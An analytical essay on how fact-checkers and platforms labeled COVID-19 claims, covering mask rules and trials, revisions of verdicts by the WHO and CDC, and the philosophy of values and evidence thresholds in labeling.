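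*Coded excerpts illustrating social media platform responses to COVID-19 misinformation* (Krishnan, Gu and colleagues, 2021) collects the platforms' rules as they stood in 2021. Facebook removed claims that a mask "does not help prevent the spread of COVID-19" and that "public health authorities do not recommend that healthy people wear masks." The second claim is very nearly what the CDC advised in March 2020, but posting it a year later broke Facebook's rules.

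Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, asked in February 2021 whether Facebook would delete posts containing Fauci's early comments. Tufekci wondered if the ban was retroactive, because that would require Facebook to remove most official advice from the first six months of the pandemic.

The ban on misreporting official advice is easier to defend than this suggests, because agencies do change their recommendations and outdated advice can do harm. But masks did not become more effective between Adams's tweet and Facebook's ban, so the tweet and the rule could not both be right about them. Facebook hadn't tried to work out which was right, and left that judgment to bodies such as the WHO and the CDC. Meta told its Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its content decisions, that during a public health emergency it removed health claims that health authorities advised were false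 and could contribute to imminent physical harm. In June 2020 the WHO had recommended masks while admitting that direct evidence was missing, so a rule that treated the opposite claim as simply false implied more certainty than the WHO had expressed.

The platforms' written rules allowed some doubt about masks. Twitter acted only against claims of fact "expressed in definitive terms." Facebook allowed questions, expressions of uncertainty, and political statements such as "COVID mandates don't work," according to the Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*. Posts that called the evidence for masks insufficient or opposed a mandate should therefore have been allowed. It is hard to know how often moderators followed these exceptions. Meta removed 27 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation of all kinds between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million on appeal. By June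 2022 it had also narrowed the banned claim to one about wearing a mask "properly." This was an improvement, because masks can work when people wear them properly and still do little in practice.

YouTube's suspension of Senator Rand Paul in August 2021 shows how much the exact wording of a claim matters. "Most of the masks you get over the counter don't work," Paul said in a video. "They don't prevent infection." YouTube removed the video and suspended him for seven days for claiming that masks are ineffective against "the contraction or transmission of COVID-19," as quoted in *YouTube suspends Rand Paul after misleading video on masks* (Associated Press, 2021). The experts in *Examining the false claims that got Rand Paul, Marjorie Taylor Greene suspended* (McCarthy, 2021) objected that people wear masks mainly to protect others. This is a good reply to "don't work" but a weaker one to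 "don't prevent infection," which is about the wearer. In April 2020 the CDC had described a cloth covering as "not intended to protect the wearer," though by 2021 it believed that masks also gave the wearer some protection.

Paul cited a Danish trial as proof, and the CDC correctly replied that the trial was "inconclusive." But the Associated Press also went too far when it told readers that it was "widely established" that masks work. Laboratory and observational evidence supported that claim, but no published randomized trial had yet shown that masks reduced COVID-19 in a community.

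The bans did not last. YouTube removed both mask claims from its list of banned content, according to TheBlaze, a conservative outlet. Twitter stopped enforcing its rules on November 23, 2022, according to a notice on its *Updates to our work on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation* (2021). In 2022, Meta asked its Oversight Board whether removal was still appropriate (Clegg, 2022, *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*). In June 2023, Meta lifted the rules in the United States and other places where the emergency was over (Engadget, *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries*).

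None of this meant that the banned claims had been found true. Meta's reasons were that the disease had become less deadly and that reliable information was easier to find. The Oversight Board noted in April 2023 that the company had never asked the health authorities to re-evaluate the claims. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* still relies on official guidance and now warns that its rules may lag behind that guidance.

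### What the trials found

Four studies give a fair picture of the randomized evidence. Bundgaard and colleagues published DANMASK-19, the Danish trial that Paul cited, in November 2020. Abaluck and colleagues published a much larger trial, conducted in Bangladeshi villages, in *Science* in 2022. Jefferson and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical research, in January 2023. Solberg and colleagues reported a Norwegian trial in the *BMJ* in 2024. In the table, a ratio below 1 favors masks, and the interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

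| Study | Outcome | Ratio, masks to no masks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DANMASK-19 | Coronavirus infection | 0.82 (0.54 to 1.23) |
| Bangladesh | COVID-like symptoms plus antibodies | 0.91 (0.82 to 1.00) |
| Cochrane review | Flu-like or COVID-like illness | 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) |
| Cochrane review | Laboratory-confirmed flu or COVID-19 | 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) |
| Norway | Self-reported respiratory symptoms | 0.71 (0.58 to 0.87) |

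In the spring of 2020, the Danish researchers randomly divided 6,024 adults into two groups. They gave each person in one group 50 surgical masks and advised them to wear a mask outside the home. After a month, 1.8% of that group and 2.1% of the other had been infected. The team had designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, and the result is compatible with anything from a 46% reduction to a 23% increase. Fewer than half of the mask group reported wearing masks as instructed. The trial also could not measure whether masks protected other people, which was the CDC's only reason for recommending them. It therefore does not show that masks "don't work," as Paul claimed, or that they do.

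In Bangladesh, the researchers promoted free masks in about half of the 600 villages in a trial of some 342,000 adults. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by antibodies fell by about 9%. The reduction was 11% in villages that received surgical masks, and 35% among people over 60 in those villages. The researchers could not rule out that cloth masks had no effect. People in the mask villages also kept further apart, which may account for some of the benefit. More seriously, Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022) pointed out that the two arms had almost the same number of confirmed cases, 1,086 with masks and 1,106 without, so the result depends on the mask arm having more people in it. Staff who knew which villages were getting masks had recruited more households there, and the extra people may have differed from the rest.

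The Cochrane review pooled trials of medical masks. Most were carried out before COVID-19, and in many of them participants often didn't wear their masks. The review concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference." Tom Jefferson, the lead author, was blunter in an interview, and commentators said science had shown masks to be useless. In March 2023 Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called "masks don't work" an "inaccurate and misleading interpretation." She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were "inconclusive."

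Soares-Weiser was right that the commentators had gone from the second of the three statements to the first. But her word "inconclusive" is milder than the authors' conclusion, which they rated as moderately certain. Her word fits the result for confirmed infections better than theirs does, because the interval runs from a 28% reduction to a 42% increase. For flu-like illness the interval is much narrower, and the authors' wording is reasonable as long as readers remember that it describes the effect of a policy of promoting masks, not the effect of wearing one all the time.

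The Norwegian trial is more encouraging, though less so than its ratio suggests. Its 4,647 adult participants either wore surgical masks in public for two weeks in early 2023 or did not. Respiratory symptoms affected 8.9% of the mask group and 12.2% of the others. But participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. The researchers also found no significant effect on COVID-19.

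Greenhalgh and colleagues drew the most favorable conclusion in a 2024 review in *Clinical Microbiology Reviews*, which combined trials with laboratory and observational studies. They concluded that masks reduce infections if people wear them correctly and consistently, and that respirators work better than surgical or cloth masks. They criticized Cochrane for pooling trials in which people wore masks only some of the time. That criticism is fair if the question is whether the device works, but less persuasive for judging public advice, because people who receive such advice will also wear masks only some of the time. Several of the review's authors had publicly argued for masks, and in observational studies the effects of other cautious habits can look like effects of masks.

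Respirators filter better than cloth masks in laboratory tests. The WHO's June 2020 guidance put the filtration of cloth anywhere from 0.7% to 60%, well below the N95 standard. An advantage for respirators has been harder to show in trials. Loeb and colleagues (2022) compared N95s with medical masks among 1,009 health workers and found COVID-19 in 9.3% and 10.5%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The health workers could also catch the virus away from work, where they were not wearing the assigned masks, which would hide some of any real advantage.

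Someone who wants protection has good reason to choose a well-fitting respirator and keep it on. For advice to a whole population, the best estimate is that surgical masks help a little, though how much is quite uncertain, and the trial evidence for cloth masks is weaker still. The case for respirators also depends on how far the virus travels through the air, a question on which the WHO and many aerosol scientists disagreed in 2020.

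## How often do such verdicts change, and does the evidence change with them?

The lab-leak and mask cases can't show how often verdicts change, because they are famous for having changed. Many other verdicts on COVID-19 claims have not changed. Fact-checkers rejected the claim that 5G phone networks spread the virus, which also spread in countries without 5G. They also rejected the claim that vaccines contain tracking microchips, which would need a power source and an antenna to report anyone's location. Nobody has since found evidence for either claim.

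Those two verdicts were never likely to change, because that would require physicists and engineers to be wrong about matters unrelated to the pandemic. The verdicts on the virus's origin concerned a single event that nobody had observed, in a city where outside investigators had little access. Verdicts probably change more often when the original evidence was thin, though nobody seems to have measured this.

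### How often fact-checkers correct themselves

*Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026), a study of the 62 members of a European fact-checking network, comes closest to measuring a revision rate. The members published 1,555 corrections between November 2013 and October 2025, roughly 1% of their approximately 156,000 fact-checks. In a random sample of 299 corrections from 2024 and 2025, 57.1% updated a fact without altering the conclusion, 21.4% fixed typing or style, and only 18.7% changed the verdict or the method behind it. If the 18.7% share held for the whole period, about one fact-check in 500 has had its verdict or method corrected.

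The true figure is probably higher, because the count includes only corrections that fact-checkers published. In the 21 months from January 2024, 19 of the 62 organizations published none. The German site CORRECTIV has published 231 corrections to about 2,200 fact-checks, while Portugal's Polígrafo has published 4 to more than 11,500. CORRECTIV's correction rate is about 300 times as high, probably because it is more willing to admit mistakes.

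The count may also miss the changes that matter most for old training data. Fact-checkers made 36.8% of the sampled corrections within a day, and even the slowest took only months. These corrections mostly fixed slips that someone noticed quickly. A verdict that new research overturns years later may not count as a correction at all. Under its *Corrections Policy*, the fact-checking site Lead Stories issues an update rather than a correction when a fact-check was right when published but "reality caught up." Its examples include a celebrity who dies a few years after a death hoax and a scientific discovery that supplies evidence where there had been none. Most of the network's members do not clearly distinguish updates from corrections.

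Measuring how often verdicts change would require drawing a random sample of old verdicts, rechecking the claims against today's evidence, and counting the verdicts that no longer hold. No such study seems to exist, although many old verdicts are available to sample. *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation* (Schlicht, 2025) covers 23,786 PolitiFact statements from 2010 to 2024, about 47% of them rated False or Pants on Fire. It tracks the wording and sources of the claims but does not examine whether any rating later changed.

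### Why agreement is not stability

Researchers have studied agreement between fact-checkers much more closely than changes in their verdicts. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to find claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and August 2022. Of 11,639 Snopes claims, 749 had a match, and 521 of those (69.6%) had the same rating on both sites. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

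| Reason for the difference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has categories that PolitiFact lacks, such as Miscaptioned and Scam | 98 |
| The two sites concentrated on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes chose Unproven and PolitiFact chose False, because of timing | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction concerned what the politician Ben Carson had written about stripping people of citizenship for voter fraud. A single conflict in 749 pairs reflects well on the journalism, but it makes the labels look more uniform than they are. For example, both sites checked a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise, and both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because office budgets had risen.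 The ratings differ for a quarter of the pairs that remain after excluding the 57 that weren't really the same claim, and anyone who merges the two sites into one dataset has to reconcile those differences.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in how PolitiFact and the Washington Post rated statements by Donald Trump. The two never disagreed about whether a statement was basically true, but agreed only moderately on how deceptive it was. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Chloe Lim, in which fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous claims.

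Agreement compares the verdicts of two fact-checkers at about the same time, so none of this measures stability, which is whether one fact-checker's verdict stays the same over time. Two fact-checkers who consult the same experts can agree completely and then both change their verdicts when the experts change their minds. Several newsrooms dismissed the lab leak theory in 2020, and several backed away from that position within weeks of each other in 2021. Fact-checkers also read one another, so their agreement is not always independent.

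Fact-checkers can disagree without either having made a mistake. On April 9, 2021, Snopes rated as Unproven the claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it False, citing the Snopes article and noting that the claim had been unproven at that time. Both ratings could have been right when published.

A fact-checker's standards can also drift unannounced. Poynter (2017) called rating an editorial method, not a scientific one, and compared editors to Supreme Court justices whose judgment may gradually shift. Such drift is hard to detect from rating totals. Schlicht found that PolitiFact's share of false ratings rose sharply from 2020. By then, however, PolitiFact was checking far more social media posts and fewer statements by politicians, so its editors may have been no stricter than before.

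### Four kinds of change

We can learn about a claim from a changed verdict only if we know why the verdict changed. Verdicts change for four main reasons, and there were examples of each during the pandemic.

| What changed | Example | What it implies about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | The CDC recommended masks after learning that people without symptoms spread the virus | The case for the claim is now stronger or weaker |
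| The standard of proof | PolitiFact withdrew its rating of an unsupported claim once scientists disputed the matter | The same evidence now counts as too little for a firm verdict |
| The authority or policy | Facebook lifted its ban on "man-made" when President Biden ordered an investigation | Nothing, unless the new authority has evidence of its own |
| The wording | USA Today narrowed a verdict on any laboratory origin to one on engineering | The old label covered claims that nobody had refuted |

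Many changes have more than one cause. Two health agencies' reversals show why it matters to separate them.

### The WHO on airborne spread

On March 28, 2020, the WHO tweeted, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It was using "airborne" in the technical sense, for diseases such as measles that spread through particles smaller than five micrometers, which can hang in the air and travel more than a meter. It believed that the coronavirus spread mainly in larger droplets that soon fall to the ground. In a scientific brief that week, the WHO made an exception for certain hospital procedures but pointed out that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. This was weak support for such an emphatic denial. Infections among close contacts fit either route, because people close to a patient also breathe in the most floating particles.

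Evidence of airborne spread soon accumulated. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State in March 2020, 53 of the 61 people present were infected or probably infected, and one singer's droplets were unlikely to have landed on all the others. In July, the aerosol scientists Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, for health agencies to recognize airborne transmission. Days later the WHO conceded that it could not rule out such spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. In April 2021 it described inhaling the virus as a route of infection, and that December it finally used the word "airborne" in its public guidance.

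The terms also changed. In 2024 the WHO published new terminology, agreed with several public health agencies, that dropped the five-micrometer dividing line. People breathe out particles in a continuous range of sizes, and quite large ones can float for a while. Someone could therefore have said in 2020 that the virus was not airborne and in 2024 that it was, without changing any beliefs about the virus itself.

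New evidence justifies only part of the delay. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's departing chief scientist, told the journal *Science* in November 2022 that the organization should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier, based on the evidence it had. If the WHO had tweeted in March 2020 that the virus spread mainly by droplets and that longer-range spread was uncertain, the tweet would have needed much less correction. Still, the WHO's later verdict was better supported than its first, and anyone can read the studies that provided the added support.

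### The CDC on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the CDC firmly denied that vaccines cause autism. The CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) reported that "no links have been found" between autism and any vaccine ingredient. A CDC fact sheet quoted in ACSH's *Vaccines, Autism, and a CDC That Blinked* began, "The evidence is clear." The agency rewrote its page on November 19, 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told the New York Times that he had ordered the change himself.

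In the revised *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC says its old statement was not "evidence-based" because research has not ruled out that infant vaccines contribute to autism. It also accuses earlier officials of spreading the statement "to prevent vaccine hesitancy." If they did, values played a direct role, because the wish to have children vaccinated took the place of evidence. The CDC gives no evidence on the page that this was their motive.

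The CDC's argument is strongest on vaccines other than the one for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). It cites four reviews, from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021, that found too little research to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The CDC could fairly have narrowed its wording to something like "studies have found no link, though they have examined some vaccines much more than others." But the newest review was already four years old when the CDC changed its verdict.

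The CDC went much further than that repair. It concedes that the reviews found strong evidence of no association for the MMR vaccine, then dismisses the underlying studies because they are observational and might have missed vulnerable subgroups. No study can rule out an effect in every conceivable subgroup, so by this standard health agencies could almost never say that one thing doesn't cause another. The CDC is far less demanding about evidence of harm. It recommends further study partly because aluminum in vaccines correlates with the rise in autism diagnoses. It also picks out a higher rate of Asperger's syndrome in one group of birth years from a large Danish study that found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders. With many such comparisons, some will look alarming by chance alone.

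The National Academies' *Statement on CDC's Changes to Guidance on Vaccines and Autism* objects that the CDC cited the Academies' work without its wider context, and it supports the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. The objection is especially awkward for the agency because two of the four reviews came from the Academies' Institute of Medicine. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, criticized the departure from the consensus "without new data." The American Academy of Pediatrics, as quoted by the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (2025), counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and concludes that there is no link. Daniel Jernigan, who had resigned from the CDC that August, described Kennedy's approach as "decision-based evidence making," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

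The CDC kept the page's old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism," but added an asterisk. According to a footnote in the CDC's stored copy from April 2026, the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican who chaired a Senate committee. Software that collected only the heading would record the opposite verdict from software that collected the key points beneath it. In July 2026 the CDC replaced the footnote with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. The rest of the page stayed the same, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). Cassidy called the edit a sign of good faith and agreed to support the administration's nominee to lead the agency.

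The verdict had changed because a new authority applied a new standard of proof, while the evidence on the page had become weaker. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reported that the July edit left in place a reference to a recently retracted 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine and autism in boys. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, reported that Kennedy's own research had not found evidence of a link by August 2026, when President Trump ordered changes to childhood vaccination.

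### The trouble with following the latest verdict

A language model that adopted the latest official verdict would have done tolerably well on airborne spread, giving a bad answer for months, then a vague one, and eventually a good one. On vaccines and autism, the same rule would have made its answer worse overnight, with no new finding to justify the change. The rule also gives no single answer when authorities disagree. In December 2025 the WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed the research again and reaffirmed that it showed no causal link, so the model's answer would depend on which agency it treated as official.

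When a verdict changes, it is better to ask what evidence came with the change than to ignore the new verdict or distrust all labels. A model that kept the WHO's verdict of March 2020 would still deny that COVID-19 is airborne, while distrusting all labels because a few changed would reopen the question of 5G. The dates of the cited studies are an easy place to start, but a recent date is not enough. The Danish study was published only months before the CDC rewrote its page, and its main result supported the old verdict.

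## When does a label set a standard of evidence, and when does it replace the evidence?

Anyone deciding whether to label a claim "false" risks labeling a true claim or leaving a false one unlabeled. How much evidence they need depends on how bad each mistake would be. A withdrawn label is therefore hard to interpret, because the evidence may have changed or someone may have changed their mind about which mistake is worse.

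### How the costs of error set a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *H* the cost of leaving a false claim unlabeled, and *S* the cost of labeling a true one. Labeling is a mistake only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is *pS*. Leaving the claim alone is a mistake only if the claim is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*H*. Labeling is the cheaper choice when *pS* < (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to:

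*p* < *H* / (*H* + *S*)

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold. It depends only on the ratio of *H* to *S*, so people can set it by deciding how many times worse one mistake is than the other, without assigning an absolute value to an infection or a ruined reputation.

That is still difficult, because the harms differ in kind and fall on different people. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (2022) lists threats to health, happiness and social institutions among the harms of leaving misleading content unlabeled. Silk (2023), however, warns that public trust suffers if people widely believe that fact-checkers are dismissing ideas unfairly. A mistaken label can also discourage people from investigating something that happened. *Risk Analysis in Automated Misinformation Detection* (2026) proposes weighting these risks by their effect on each group that has a stake in the decision.

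Suppose the evidence gives a claim a 0.25 probability of being true. In a deadly outbreak, a platform might consider it nine times as bad to leave a false health claim alone as to label a true one. It would then label any claim whose probability of being true is below a threshold of 0.9, including this one. If a wrong label would be four times as bad as a missing one, the threshold would be 0.2, and the platform would leave the claim alone. The table shows both cases and two others, with the lesser harm in each ratio set at 1.

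| *p* | *H*:*S* | Threshold | Expected cost of labeling | Expected cost of not labeling | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9:1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 6.75 | Label |
| 0.25 | 1:4 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Leave alone |
| 0.10 | 1:4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Label |
| 0.80 | 9:1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.80 | Label |

Suppose that the platform lifts a label from a claim whose probability is 0.25. The probability may have been 0.25 all along, while the ratio of harms moved from 9:1 to 1:4 as the outbreak faded. Or the ratio may have been 1:4 all along, and new evidence raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.25. In both cases the public sees the label appear and later disappear, but people learned something about the claim only in the second.

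### Labeling a claim that is probably true

In the last row of the table, the threshold is 0.9, so the platform labels a claim that has an 80% chance of being true. That result is uncomfortable, but values still seem to play only an indirect role, because the possible harm has not changed the estimate of *p*, and evidence that raised *p* above 0.9 would prevent the label.

But the calculation is about whether to act, and a label is also a statement. People sensibly leave a building when the fire alarm rings, even if most alarms are false, and they can leave without claiming that the building is on fire. Similarly, a platform may have good reason to attach a warning to a claim that is probably true, but if it calls the claim "false," it tells readers something it does not believe. It could instead write "unproven, and dangerous to rely on," which is accurate at *p* = 0.8. High stakes can justify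 an earlier warning, but "false" should require a low *p* whatever the stakes. The consequences of a mistake can still help to decide whether "low" means 0.05 or 0.2.

The formula also breaks down if *S* is negative, which happens when the person applying the label thinks suppressing the claim would do good even if it is true. In early 2020, an official might have thought that "masks protect shoppers" would empty the shelves and leave nurses without masks, whether or not it was true. With *H* at 9 and *S* at −1, the threshold is 9/8. No probability can exceed 1, so the official's values would decide the label and no amount of evidence could change it. Critics who accused officials of lying about masks were in effect accusing them of reasoning this way, though with little evidence.

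### What "direct" and "indirect" can mean

Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, finds three different distinctions behind Douglas's rule against a direct role for values. They give different answers about whether a fact-checker breaks the rule by rating "masks don't work" False partly to keep people from catching the virus.

One logical distinction goes back to Hempel: values cannot make a hypothesis more or less probable, but they can help to choose the rule for accepting it. A misinformation rating is therefore legitimate if the claim's danger led the fact-checker to settle for somewhat less evidence, but it is a mistake in reasoning if the fact-checker took the danger as a sign that the claim was untrue. Hardly anyone would admit to that mistake, and a fact-checker accused of it can always answer that they only adjusted the standard.

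Another reading distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it as a basis for action, and holds that values may influence only acceptance. The risk of infection would then be a good reason for a platform to treat the mask claim as false when deciding which posts to recommend. It would not entitle a fact-checker to tell readers that the claim is false, because they will take the rating as a statement of what the fact-checker believes. This is the strictest of the three readings, and it explains why it is wrong to call a claim "false" at *p* = 0.8. Its weakness is that philosophers disagree about where belief ends and acceptance begins. Some pragmatists, for example, define a belief as something a person is prepared to act on.

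The distinction closest to Douglas's own writing concerns consequences, and Elliott suggests two ways to make it precise. In the first, values have an indirect role when they concern the consequences of error, and a direct role otherwise. In the second, they have an indirect role when they concern consequences that someone foresees but does not intend, and a direct role when the consequences are intended. The mask rating is classified differently under the two versions. The fact-checker's concern about infections that follow from leaving a false claim alone is indirect under the first, because those infections are a consequence of error, but direct under the second, because the fact-checker intends to prevent them. The first version works better for labels, because most fact-checkers hope that their work will do some good, and under the second nearly all of them would be giving values an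 improper role.

According to Elliott, the idea that only the consequences of error should count comes from Douglas's ethics, in which scientists must avoid causing harm through recklessness or negligence but need not bring about the best possible outcome. Someone who thinks scientists must bring about the best outcome would count every consequence, including any benefit of suppressing a harmful truth. Douglas's narrower duty suits fact-checkers better because readers consult a fact-checker to find out what is true, and they would have little reason to do so if the ratings depended on what it would be good for them to think.

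Even a clear distinction may be hard to enforce. Elliott imagines a regulatory scientist who hates the chemical industry and chooses a model that tends to overestimate toxicity. The scientist may want to avoid declaring a toxic chemical safe by mistake, or may want to cost the industry money, and may not know which motive prevailed. Outsiders know even less, and members of a team can have different motives for the same decision. In *Douglas on Values*, Elliott (2013) later looked to Douglas's remarks about the goals of scientific work and openness about values for a better approach.

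Sometimes the person who applies a label has no relevant motive. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, points out that people follow conventions and use opaque algorithms without weighing the consequences themselves, and that the values behind such judgments may belong to institutions or to people in the past. A moderator who deleted "man-made" posts in 2021 may only have checked them against a list, and whoever wrote the list had weighed the consequences. Studying the rules and the record of a verdict is therefore more useful than guessing at motives.

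### Harm as a reason to check a claim

Harm can directly affect which claims fact-checkers decide to check, before they reach any verdict. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) notes that they choose claims by possible harm and prominence. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, describes a formal procedure for making this choice, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out since 2024. The procedure draws on 250 inaccurate or misleading claims, some of which had contributed to real harm while similar-looking ones had not.

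Under the procedure, fact-checkers first ask whether the claim, if believed, would give people a substantively false understanding. If it wouldn't, they stop there, as with a report of a plane crash that names the wrong type of plane. They then ask whether enough people believe the claim to cause a particular harm, and finally whether those people have the means and the motive to act. The number of believers needed varies greatly with the harm. Thousands of people believed the "Pizzagate" story about a pedophile ring in a Washington restaurant, but it took only one of them to attack the restaurant. A damaging boycott needs thousands of people to take part.

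The fact-checker decides whether a claim is false before considering harm, so a claim cannot count as false because it is frightening. The procedure can also lead to less intervention, since it identifies false claims that regulators could safely leave alone. But deciding whether a claim is false depends on what an audience would understand, which requires some judgment. A fact-checker might decide, as in the aluminum foil example, that readers will take "linked to" to mean "causes." Cunliffe-Jones also acknowledges that different users may apply the criteria inconsistently, and wants independent researchers to compare the predictions with what actually happens.

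After choosing a claim, a fact-checker can count the same harm again, as part of *H*, when deciding how much evidence is enough.

### Signs of each role

An outsider can start with the reasons given for a verdict. Values may well have replaced the evidence if the only reasons are the danger of the claim or the reputation of the person who made it, but probably have not if the reasons are studies, records or measurements. Expert opinion falls in between, because it is evidence, but *Detecting Fake News* (Stewart, 2021) warns against labeling content as misinformation merely because it contradicts the majority, particularly in an emerging crisis, when the experts themselves may be unsure. This test is not conclusive, because someone can decide on a verdict first and look for studies afterwards.

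A better test is whether new evidence would change the verdict. Douglas observed that values in an indirect role matter less as uncertainty shrinks, while values that stand in for evidence matter as much as before. Elliott objects that it can take years to see how someone responds to new evidence, and that a person who never changes their mind can always claim that a mistake would be catastrophic. The formula helps with the second objection. Someone who keeps a label on a claim at *p* = 0.95 implies that *H* is more than 19 times *S*, and other people can dispute that number. Fact-checkers could shorten the wait by writing down in advance what evidence would change their minds.

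The remaining sign is whether equally supported claims receive equal treatment. This test is fair only when the stakes are similar, because different stakes justify different standards of evidence. The best comparisons are between opposite exaggerations about the same subject, or between two people who make the same claim. By that standard, it was a bad sign when journalists disregarded the lab-leak theory because Donald Trump was promoting it.

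PolitiFact's 2020 rating of Li-Meng Yan's claim that the virus was man-made does reasonably well on these signs. The rating was based on the genome and expert opinion, and PolitiFact withdrew it once scientists disagreed in public, which is new but weak evidence. PolitiFact did less well on equal treatment. It rated the unsupported claim about fluoride, aluminum and Alzheimer's False, but left Yan's claim, which it also called unsupported, unrated. The dispute among scientists may justify the difference, or PolitiFact may have decided that wrongly dismissing Yan would be worse than it had thought. The original rating looks like overconfidence about the evidence, and nothing in the article suggests that a wish to prevent harm had replaced the evidence.

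Facebook's rule against posts claiming that masks do not help prevent the spread of COVID-19 does worse, because Facebook let the health authorities decide whether claims were true and did not weigh the evidence itself. The rule's condition that a claim could contribute to imminent physical harm is reasonable, since it only selects which false claims to remove.

Meta lifted the rule in 2023 because the disease was less deadly and people had better access to reliable information. Both are reasons to think that *H* had fallen. A lower *H* can justify lifting a label, as the first two rows of the table show, but without reassessing the claims, Meta had no current estimate of *p* to compare with the new threshold.

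Facebook's two mask rules also didn't apply to posts that exaggerated the evidence for masks, for example by saying that trials had proved that masks stop the virus. This difference in treatment is defensible if too much faith in masks is less dangerous than too little, but the WHO had warned that masks could create a false sense of security. On balance, Facebook's rule replaced evidence mainly with the word of an authority and only partly with a value judgment.

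### Could fact-checkers report the uncertainty instead?

All of this assumes that someone has to decide whether to call a claim false. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, denies that scientists need to make such decisions. Betz argues that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should determine collective goals, rather than a handful of experts who build their own values into their findings. Betz grants that scientists would need value judgments if they had to give plain yes-or-no answers under uncertainty, but argues that they can give hedged answers instead. Jeffrey had suggested reporting probabilities, and Betz adds ranges, statements about what is possible, and conditional findings such as "if we accept this rate of error, then the chemical causes cancer."

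Douglas objects that scientists would still have to judge whether the evidence for the hedged statement is good enough. Rudner made the same objection to reporting probabilities. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as secure as "coal burns," which people accept without weighing the consequences of being wrong. In the extreme case, they can say that nobody knows. Betz takes as his model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its report authors. It distinguishes six levels of understanding, from a process that scientists barely understand to one for which they can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each.

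Brown's *For Values in Science* collects several answers to this proposal. Different methods of estimating a probability give different results, so a scientist still has to choose among them. Research also involves many earlier judgments, such as whether a growth on a rat's liver is a tumor, and scientists cannot pass all of them on to someone else. Hedging also makes a statement safer but less informative, and deciding how much to hedge requires a view about what people need to know. This last answer matters most for fact-checks, because someone who wonders whether drinking bleach cures COVID-19 needs to be told more than that the evidence has limitations.

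A hedged category such as "not enough information" also needs a boundary. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes an automated system in which a model judges each claim against retrieved passages. The system accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the model found at least one passage pointing the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. If the verdict fails this or another check, the system changes it to "not enough information." The fallback is sensible, but someone had to choose 0.6, and a different threshold would put some claims in a different category.

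If a fact-checker reports that *p* is 0.25, a platform still needs a threshold to decide whether to add a notice to a post or reduce its distribution. Betz's proposal moves the threshold from the fact-checker to the platform. That would be an improvement, because the fact-checker would be responsible for *p* and the platform for *H* and *S*, and the public could see which of them had changed. NewsGuard did something similar with words instead of numbers by keeping "unsubstantiated" separate from "false," which is why it had no standard to revise when opinion shifted in 2021.

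### Should values stay out altogether, or play a larger part?

Brown describes a near consensus among specialists against the value-free ideal, but it has recently gained defenders. Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, argue that value freedom is worth pursuing. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, attack the argument from inductive risk. They think it shows only that scientists can be wrong, which everyone already accepted. A statistical threshold helps scientists decide whether their data show an effect, but scientists accept a theory only after testing it in several ways. In the dioxin case, the experiments were too small to show whether low doses were harmless, and larger ones would have cost more. If scientists let social values decide, they would treat that question as settled without having answered it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç add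 that people have no shared method for settling disagreements about social values, so a conclusion that rests on them is harder to justify to others.

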